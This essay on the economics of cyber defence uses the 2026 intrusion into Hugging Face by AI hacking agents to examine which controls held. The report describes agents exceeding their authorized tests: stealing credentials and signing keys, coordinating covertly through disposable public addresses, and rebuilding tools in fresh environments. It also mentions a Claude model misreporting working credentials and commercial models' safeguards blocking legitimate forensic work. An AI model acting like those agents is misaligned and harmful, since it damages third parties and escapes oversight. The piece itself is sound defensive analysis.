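The agents got furthest where no such rule existed. Noze identifies three ordinary mistakes: a credential shared between clusters had full administrator powers, programs that the agents had taken over could read the key that signs access tokens, and the agents could reach a key to the company's private network. Hatagale adds that a storage program had permission to start new programs anywhere in a cluster, and that no rule rejected programs that requested dangerous privileges. Hugging Face did not block its clusters' programs from fetching cloud credentials until after the intrusion.

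Two cases in OpenAI's report show the value of narrow permissions. In both, an agent stole a working credential, and the damage depended on what that credential permitted. An agent running GPT-5.6 obtained a machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. Another agent, running a more persistent research model, used a compromised program's access token to read the secret that gave access to several clusters.

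These refusals are weaker evidence than they look. The agents had other routes, so nobody knows whether they would have got past a barrier on their only path. They also seem to have avoided causing damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang would have run them for real, and might have tried much harder to get past the same permissions.

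### Controls that made the agents start again

The agents worked from temporary environments that started empty each time. According to Hugging Face's account, excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they rebuilt their tools and recovered their communication channels in each one, then carried on. A person would find this maddening after a few rounds, but software needs only a modest number of model tokens to do it, and nothing suggests that it deterred the agents.

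Closing the attackers' communication channels also did little, because they sent commands and results through more than a hundred disposable addresses on ordinary public websites and moved to another when one stopped working. Noze points out that reputation-based filters wouldn't catch this traffic, because those sites have excellent reputations.

Removing access altogether worked better, at least for a while. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. The staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it early on 6 July with a rebuilt one that no longer gave the agents a shared login.

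The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on the 8th, so the rebuild delayed their internet access by a day at most. They didn't regain administrator access until 13 July, a week after the rebuild, and needed a previously unknown flaw in the server software to do it. A week is long enough for a human team to investigate, but OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet realize that the agents had been coordinating with one another.

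OpenAI also missed a theft the second time. When the agents regained administrator powers, they stole the key that signs the server's access tokens and left a copy in storage that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents from a different model found the copy and used it to create a new administrator login. Removing an intruder works only if the defender also replaces every credential the intruder stole, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the theft.

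### How long stolen credentials sat unused

Short-lived credentials also protect less when an attacker steals the signing key. At Hugging Face, the agents used a stolen key to make valid access tokens whenever they wanted, so it no longer mattered how quickly each token expired. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in hardware that signs with them but never releases them, as device-bound credentials do.

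The earlier calculation of how expiry affects a thief assumed that an AI agent uses a stolen token within a minute, but the Hugging Face agents were sometimes slower. They shared the first stolen production credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them. At 19:32 on Saturday, they found a private key to the company's source code and marked it for later use. OpenAI's list of events first shows them searching that code at 22:59 on Sunday, more than 27 hours later.

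If the company had replaced that key every day, the stolen copy would have expired by then. But the agents still controlled some of the company's machines and might have stolen the replacement too. Hugging Face lists long-lived credentials among the weaknesses the agents exploited, but the published accounts don't give the credentials' lifetimes.

### Alerts that did not bring a response

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack, but accounts differ on what went wrong next. Hatagale writes that the system combined the separate signals into a clear picture of an attack but never raised the alert's priority or paged the staff on call. Noze writes that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. Hugging Face says that combining the signals exposed the intrusion, which fits Hatagale's account better, but it doesn't say when they were combined. The agents gained most of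 their access over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had a similar failure. Its monitoring flagged unusual scanning of the internal network on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking tests and saw that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

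The agents needed almost four hours to gain full control of a machine and more than six to control several clusters, so a team that removed them within three hours of their first command would have stopped them before they did either. This assumes the alert came early, which the published timelines don't establish.

Taking many actions also makes an automated attacker more likely to be noticed. Suppose a defender has a 1 in 5,000 chance of noticing each hostile action. A person who needs 500 actions has about a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed. The agents took about 12,700 actions from Saturday onward, so their chance would be about 8%. Failed attempts cost an agent very little money, but each one gives the defender another chance to catch the attack, provided that somebody responds.

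Defenders can also recognize agents by their behavior. Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a skilled step with a malformed command. The agents also left an encryption key in their logs. With the key, investigators recovered four times as many stolen secrets as an ordinary search of the logs had found, according to noze.

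In this case, AI safeguards meant for attackers hindered the investigators, while the attackers were running without them. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

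### The 2025 espionage campaign and the firewall campaign

Anthropic disclosed an earlier case in November 2025. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes the AI as following a script while it mapped systems, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and analyzed what it found. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each attack. The model sometimes reported having credentials that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results.

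Anthropic stopped the campaign by closing the attackers' accounts, a control that only a model's provider can apply. It did not compare the defenses of the targets where the attack succeeded with those where it failed. The attackers succeeded against a few of the 30 targets, which could mean that ordinary controls stopped most of the attacks, or that Anthropic closed the accounts before the attackers had finished.

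In February 2026, Amazon described a campaign in which a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries over about five weeks. The attacker logged in through management pages open to the internet, using weak passwords on accounts with no second login check. Amazon saw no use of flaws in the firewalls.

According to Amazon, the attacker gave up on well-defended networks and moved to easier ones. The break-even rule predicts this for an opportunist with many alternatives. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skill and relied on AI for scale, so a defense that turned this attacker away might not stop a more capable one. A second login check would probably have stopped most of these logins, as it stopped the bots in Google's 2018 data.

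Some AI agents have got in by equally simple means. *Every credential was a read*, by Delinea, which sells access controls, notes that three Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

### The NCSC's warning

Britain's NCSC warned on 24 November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving tools built for authorized testing, most prominently ARTEX. Martin gives no number for the rise.

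None of the weaknesses was new, and a typical criminal could already get every ability the tools gave attackers. The NCSC said the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failure and cost little to run at scale. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. This fits the earlier argument that cheap attempts mostly add targets that attackers used to ignore.

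The NCSC said that good standard practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, as ARTEX was in the decoy tests. But agencies mostly hear about attacks that somebody noticed, so the NCSC's cases probably overstate how noisy AI attacks are in general.

AI attacks may become quieter. Kramarz (2026), writing for Cisco Talos in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, compares most public AI attacks to a penetration test, which looks for weaknesses without trying to hide. Kramarz expects this to change once attackers train or instruct their agents to be stealthy rather than fast, and the NCSC also warns that future tools may value stealth over speed. A quieter agent would probably have to make fewer attempts or space them out, either of which would reduce its advantage over a person.

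### Why breakout times were already falling

CrowdStrike has published an average breakout time for criminal intrusions each year. The fall began well before AI agents could carry out an intrusion.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

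The time intruders took to move from one machine to a second halved between 2021 and 2024. Criminals had become more specialized, and some groups now only break in and sell the access to others, who arrive with a practiced plan. Attackers also relied more on stolen logins and on remote-control software that companies already use, so they had less need to sneak malicious programs past security software. CrowdStrike found that 79% of the intrusion activity it detected in 2024 involved no malicious software, compared with 40% in 2019. Once an intruder has a login that works on many machines, a simple script can reach a second one in seconds. The fastest case took 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025.

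AI may have contributed to the larger drop in 2025. The average fell by about 21% a year from 2021 to 2024, and another year at that rate would have brought it to 38 minutes. The actual average was nine minutes lower. Those nine minutes are a rough upper limit on the effect of AI that can be inferred from this series, and other changes in criminal practice could explain them too. The average also covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected among its customers, so a change in its customers or detection methods can affect it.

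The Hugging Face agents took much longer than 29 minutes. An organization that takes 30 minutes to respond is therefore mostly at risk from criminals with stolen logins and ready-made scripts. This supports MalwareTech's doubts about how much AI has changed so far. Agents may catch up quickly if criminals give them the same logins and plans.

### What the annual reports count

The 2025 reports from Verizon and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, rank the routes into a network differently.

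| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or abused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| An exploited vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

The two companies see different victims. Verizon collects data from many contributors and examined more than 12,000 breaches, while Mandiant reports on cases its own staff investigated, which tend to be serious. Protecting logins would therefore look more valuable in Verizon's data, while faster patching would look more valuable in Mandiant's.

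These shares also limit how many breaches any single control can prevent. If hardware keys stopped every breach that began with stolen credentials or phishing, and no attacker switched to another route, breaches would fall by at most 38% on Verizon's figures and 30% on Mandiant's. Some attackers would switch, so the real benefit would be smaller. Patching has a similar limit and is slow in practice. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices, and the median fix took 32 days.

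The categories also leave out what happens after entry. Hugging Face's intruders used leaked user access tokens and a flaw in how the company processed datasets, so the case could go in either of the first two rows. They then advanced mostly by stealing credentials, which neither row covers. First-access figures therefore understate what a company gains from credentials that are limited in scope, short-lived or impossible to copy.

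### Why breach records can't rank controls

Breach reports mostly describe attacks that succeeded, which can make a good control look useless. Suppose that 90% of companies use a second login check and that 60% of breached companies had one. Companies without the check would be six times as likely to be breached as the others, because they make up 10% of all companies but 40% of the victims. A reader who saw only the 60% figure might conclude that the check does little. Few breach reports give the share of all companies that use a control, which this calculation needs.

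Even the factor of six wouldn't prove that the check worked, because companies that buy one are also more likely to patch quickly and to have staff watching at night. No public dataset comes from randomly assigning controls to companies, so every comparison mixes the effect of a control with the habits of the companies that chose it. The Hugging Face records avoid part of this problem because they show the same attacker meeting different controls within days. However, they cover only one company and one unusual attacker.

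Investigators also have to infer whether an attacker used AI. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew from the pattern of activity that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Criminals won't supply that kind of confirmation, so some attacks attributed to AI may be ordinary scripts, and a person using AI quietly may look like any other intruder.

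Most of the detailed accounts come from interested parties. Elastic matches each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules in its own product, and Hatagale's company sells security testing. Their descriptions of what failed are useful and mostly consistent, but a vendor has little reason to report that its own kind of product made no difference. Hugging Face and OpenAI had reputations to protect, but their separate records match on the stolen credentials and on the account where the agents stored files. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike check its main findings.

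Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded actions against a company's own defenses and noting which action first sets off an alarm. That would let companies compare controls on the same attack, which breach reports don't allow. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay, shows representative commands with the credentials and internal names removed, so a defender would have to reconstruct much of the attack first. Because the recorded actions are fixed, a replay would also show only that a control detected action 4,000, for example, and not what the agents would have tried next if the control had blocked them.

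## Where should a defender spend the next unit of money?

Breach records can't tell a company which control to buy next, so it has to estimate what each one would save. The usual starting point is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it, a company estimates the loss *L* that a breach would cause, the chance *q*₀ of a breach now, and the lower chance *q*(*z*) if it spends *z* more. The net benefit is

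(*q*₀ − *q*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar.

The most vulnerable system doesn't always deserve the most money. The 2016 paper gives the example of an appliance maker with a set of records that would cost $100 million to lose and has a 20% chance of a breach. The first $1 million spent on security halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $10 million. The second cuts it by $3.3 million and the fourth by $1 million, which only matches the amount spent, so spending stops at $4 million. Another set of records with the same value and an 80% chance of a breach gets only $3 million. The example assumes that the weakest systems are the easiest to fix, so $3 million lowers the second set's chance of a breach to about 1%.

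Gordon and Loeb found that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for two broad families of curves. Mathematicians later extended this result to many other curves, but not all. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructed curves that satisfy the original conditions but put the best level at almost 50%. Slightly relaxing one condition brought it close to 100%.

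The 37% rule can mislead a company that is considering a hard barrier, because the rule assumes that risk falls gradually. Suppose a barrier costs $120,000 and removes an expected loss of $200,000. Buying it would leave the company $80,000 better off, although the rule would have capped spending at $74,000.

*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that a coming technology can lower the optimal amount to spend today. A control that next year's AI models will get past has only a year to recover its cost.

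### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat attacks as unaffected by improvements in defense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who decides how many attempts to make. This attacker makes none if the chance that an attempt succeeds is below 1 − e^(−*c*/*v*), where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *v* the gain from a success. When *c* is small compared with *v*, this is almost the same as the break-even rule.

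In one of the paper's illustrations, scaled here to dollars, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $10,000 and succeeds 75% of the time. Spending $10,000 on defense cuts that chance to half of its original value, and spending $20,000 cuts it to a third.

A defender who expected a single attempt would spend about $17,000. But the attacker would then make three or four attempts and get in 69% of the time, so the defender's total cost would be about $86,000. Spending $69,000 instead would make attacking unprofitable and give the defender the lowest total cost.

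If an AI agent could make each attempt for $500, deterring it would cost about $1.5 million. The defender would do best to spend nothing on gradual improvements, because the agent could retry until it got in. This result assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. It is the strongest economic argument for hard barriers and for a team that responds to alerts, since either one stops the agent from getting in through cheap retries.

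### A bot filter or a closed path?

Most organizations face a mix of attackers, and the best purchase depends on that mix. In a hypothetical example, a company loses $200,000 a year to attacks and can afford one more control at $40,000 a year.

A bot filter at the login page prevents 95% of the losses from scripted bots, 10% of those from AI agents and 5% of those from human attackers. Closing a path, such as connections between office computers, prevents 60% of the losses from every kind of attacker, and the other 40% comes from attackers who find another way. Human attackers always cause a fifth of the losses, and AI agents gradually replace the bots.

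| Share of losses caused by AI agents | Net saving, bot filter | Net saving, closed path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $114,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 40% | $46,000 | $80,000 |
| 60% | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| 80% | −$22,000 | $80,000 |

The better choice changes when agents cause 20% of the losses. The company would hardly notice if it judged the filter by the share of bots it stopped, because that share would stay at 95%.

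The crossover point depends on the assumptions. It would be 38% if the filter stopped half of the agents' attacks, and about 25% if agents added new losses instead of replacing the bots. If closing the path prevented only 30% of losses, the crossover point would be 55%. That may be the more realistic figure for a single path, since the agents at Hugging Face usually went around the barriers they met.

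Buying both controls isn't always sensible, because each reduces the losses the other can prevent. With no agents, the filter would leave $46,000 in losses. Closing the path as well would cost $40,000 and save only $27,600. Near the crossover, both controls are worth buying.

These are shares of losses. Scripted bots can make 99% of the attempts on a company's systems and still cause a small part of the damage. Nobody publishes reliable figures for how losses divide among bots, people and agents, so a company has to estimate the shares from its own incidents and those of similar firms.

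### Attackers who move to other victims

Part of what a control saves its owner may become somebody else's loss. Suppose a thief robs one of ten similar shops every month, always the least protected, and takes $10,000. Each shop would pay a lot to avoid being the least protected. But once all ten have bought the same protection, the thief still robs one a month, and the shops have also lost the money they spent on protection.

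*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) shows formally that defenders spend more than is good for them as a group, except when the targets are very valuable. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, study an attacker who picks the least protected target. They find that organizations spend too much when they hold little of one another's information. A company that holds its partners' data may spend too little, because it doesn't pay for the harm a breach does to them.

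In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers judge a target by its value multiplied by their chance of success, so a fairly well-defended bank can be more attractive than a badly defended bakery. The paper also argues, by analogy rather than from the model, that companies will spend too little on pooling their alerts, since everyone benefits from a shared warning no matter who paid for it.

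Some attackers do move on to easier targets, as when the attacker in the firewall campaign gave up on well-defended networks. That is a good outcome for a company spending its own money. Governments and large suppliers should put more weight on controls that remove a means of access for attackers everywhere, such as automatically disabling leaked keys or shipping products without shared default passwords.

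### The time that honest users lose

A control's price usually leaves out the time legitimate users spend on it. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) valued that time at twice the minimum wage, which made one hour from each of the 180 million American adults then online worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, checking web addresses for a minute a day would have cost the country $15.9 billion a year, while phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Even for someone on the minimum wage, anti-phishing advice that took more than about three minutes a year to follow would cost more than it could save.

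If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers had needed a $10 assisted password reset, the bank would have spent $48 million, most of what phishing cost the whole country.

Under Herley's test, the burden of a precaution should be smaller than the harm it prevents, which is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim multiplied by the harm to each victim. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that prevents it entirely should take each user at most one second a day.

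The $60 million was Herley's own estimate and is now old. But if losses per user were 20 times as high, the three minutes would become only an hour a year, and a minute a day comes to six hours. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate is much too low. The same reasoning also applies to controls inside a company. If 1,000 employees each spend ten extra seconds on a login check five times a day, 220 days a year, the company loses about 3,000 hours, worth $122,000 at $40 an hour, which may well be more than the price of the product.

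### Customers who send an AI agent

Some honest customers now let AI agents shop or book for them, and a control that looks for automation will block those agents too. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example has 100,000 honest logins a day worth $2 each, and 100 hijacked accounts a day that cost it $20 each. Blocking all automation would save the shop at most $2,000 a day. If 1% of honest logins came from agents, blocking them would cost the same amount, and at 5% the shop would lose at least $8,000 a day overall.

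An honest agent and a hostile one may run on the same model and use the same browser, so the shop can't easily tell them apart by behavior. It can instead check what each has permission to do. A customer could give an agent its own access token that might allow orders up to $100 to a saved address but not changes to the password or address. The shop could ask the customer to approve larger orders on a phone. Someone who stole the token would gain little, and the shop would no longer need to guess whether a visitor was human.

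*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance from several government agencies for organizations that design, deploy and operate agents. Inside these organizations' networks, their own agents can run into rate limits and touch decoys meant for intruders. A defender that expects to use many agents should therefore prefer narrow permissions to controls that react to speed or repetition.

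### Barriers or AI defenders?

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, argues that companies shouldn't spend the money on AI that hunts for intruders, because attacks were fast long before AI. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, and WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. He recommends defenses that work however fast the attack is, including two more besides isolated login secrets and firewall rules between employees' computers. The first is a different local administrator password on every computer. Companies often set up machines in bulk with the same password, so a thief who steals it from one of 500 computers can open all 500. The second is security software that cuts off an infected computer and locks its user's account without waiting for an analyst.

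The worms show that automated attacks are old, and WannaCry, which spread through Windows file sharing, supports the advice on connections. The worms don't show that protecting login secrets works, because WannaCry didn't need any. Emotet, another example, infected 1.6 million systems by sending emails that seemed to come from people the victims knew. The advice on passwords rests on MalwareTech's experience of how ransomware gangs move through networks. The essay gives no figures for how many attacks any of the four defenses stopped.

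The essay also calls AI attacks extremely rare and expensive, which is out of date. In July 2026, SecurityWeek quoted the NCSC as saying it had not yet seen a real intrusion that was fully autonomous from start to finish. But by November the NCSC was reporting more AI-assisted attacks, and newer models have made them much cheaper. This doesn't weaken the advice much, because a barrier that removes an attack path removes it for human and AI attackers alike.

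MalwareTech objects to AI defenders mostly because of delay. A language model might take between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to read an alert as long as MalwareTech's essay, but much of the delay comes afterward, while the company decides what to do. Automatically isolating the computer avoids that wait, and MalwareTech argues that a company can always reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network".

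The case for automatic isolation is convincing for laptops. If it wrongly cuts off 50 employees a year, for two hours each at $50 an hour, the mistakes cost $5,000. If it also halves a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million ransomware loss, it saves an average of $25,000 a year. But disconnecting a server that takes customers' orders might cost $20,000 an hour, so a single two-hour mistake would cost more than isolation saves in a year.

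Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, makes a similar point in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal when something works, which suits automation. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and they act on systems that people are using. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to approve the action and answer for it. Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating a laptop does well on all five, while isolating an order server does badly on at least three.

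Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's commentary on the post, lists what usually delays defenders: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change. An AI product does none of these. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly notes in *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) that an automated cloud team may patch flaws in hours, while a team with an old, hand-installed application may need months, and a factory may have to stop production. If approval takes three weeks, finding a flaw a day sooner shortens the company's exposure by less than 5%.

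Chismon offers an argument but no measurements, and the best available test partly contradicts it. The AI defenders tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues closed off whole networks cheaply, but they had no customers to disturb. That fits the view that AI can already do the technical work and that the risk to a running business holds it back. The NCSC is building its own AI defense system, Cyber Shield, which suggests that it also sees the problem as temporary. The Record quotes the agency as saying AI-driven attacks could overwhelm traditional defenses. Chismon still tells organizations not to wait for Cyber Shield.

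Some defensive tasks give a clear signal and are easy to undo. For example, it is easy to check whether a revoked key has stopped working, and the owner can issue another. Money for AI defense is probably best spent on tasks like this first.

### Defending the stages that AI makes cheap

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose measuring how much each new model cuts the cost of each stage to help defenders decide which stages to protect first.

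The study started from more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack. Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. The table gives the average share of the cost at each stage of an attack.

| Stage | Share of attacker's cost |
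|---|---|
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Building the attack tools | 36% |
| Delivering them | 8% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% |
| Installing a foothold | 3% |
| Communicating with it | 6% |
| Stealing or destroying | 18% |

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting weaknesses (6%). They concluded that AI would help attackers stay hidden, which matters most when attackers install a foothold and communicate with it.

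That conclusion is less useful than it sounds because, by the paper's own cost figures, those two stages account for only about a tenth of an attacker's costs, so even free help with them would save the attacker little. The test is also badly out of date, since it allowed the model only 30 commands per challenge and much stronger models now finish whole networks.

The first two stages, research and building tools, account for 55% of an attack's cost and mostly happen on the attacker's own computers. A defender can make research a bit harder by removing leaked keys and unnecessary public details, but can't do much to make building tools more expensive. If AI made both stages free, a $100,000 attack would cost $45,000, and the defender would have to add the missing $55,000 somewhere else. The framework is good for noticing which old protection has disappeared, but it is a weaker guide to where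 the replacement should go, because that depends on what the defender can control cheaply. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest comparing defenses by the cost they impose on attackers, which seems the more promising use of their method.

### A bank, a small firm and a public website

A bank's accounts are valuable enough that a charge of a few dollars per attempt won't deter attackers, and those whom other companies turn away may well try the bank next. Its next dollar should probably go to device-bound logins, calls back to a known number before large payments, and stopping stolen money before it leaves. Defenses that slow attackers are also worth buying, because the bank can afford night staff who can use the extra time. At a million logins a day, a ten-second check on each would take about 2,800 hours of customers' time daily, so the bank should save its checks for unusual payments.

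Slowing an attacker does little for a small firm, which usually has nobody watching. The shortage of skilled attackers used to protect such firms, but AI agents are weakening that protection. A small firm's best purchases are barriers that keep working without attention, and many of these come with software it already pays for. Suppose a firm has a 5% yearly chance of losing $100,000, and that turning on unique administrator passwords and closing unused connections cuts the expected loss by 30%. The change saves $1,500 a year on average, so it pays for itself within the first year if a technician needs 20 hours at $60 an hour. A subscription to an AI defense product would have to give a better return than that, and somebody would still need to act on its findings.

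A public website has to let strangers in. Small charges and shared limits on new accounts make sense if each account is worth little to a thief, but they make less sense against programs that only copy pages. If a site gets 100,000 visits a month and a puzzle adds two seconds to each, readers lose about 56 hours a month, worth about $1,100 at $20 an hour. If the copying adds $300 a month to the hosting bill, paying it would be better for readers than adding the puzzle. Giving a hardware key to each of the few people who can edit the site doesn't burden readers.
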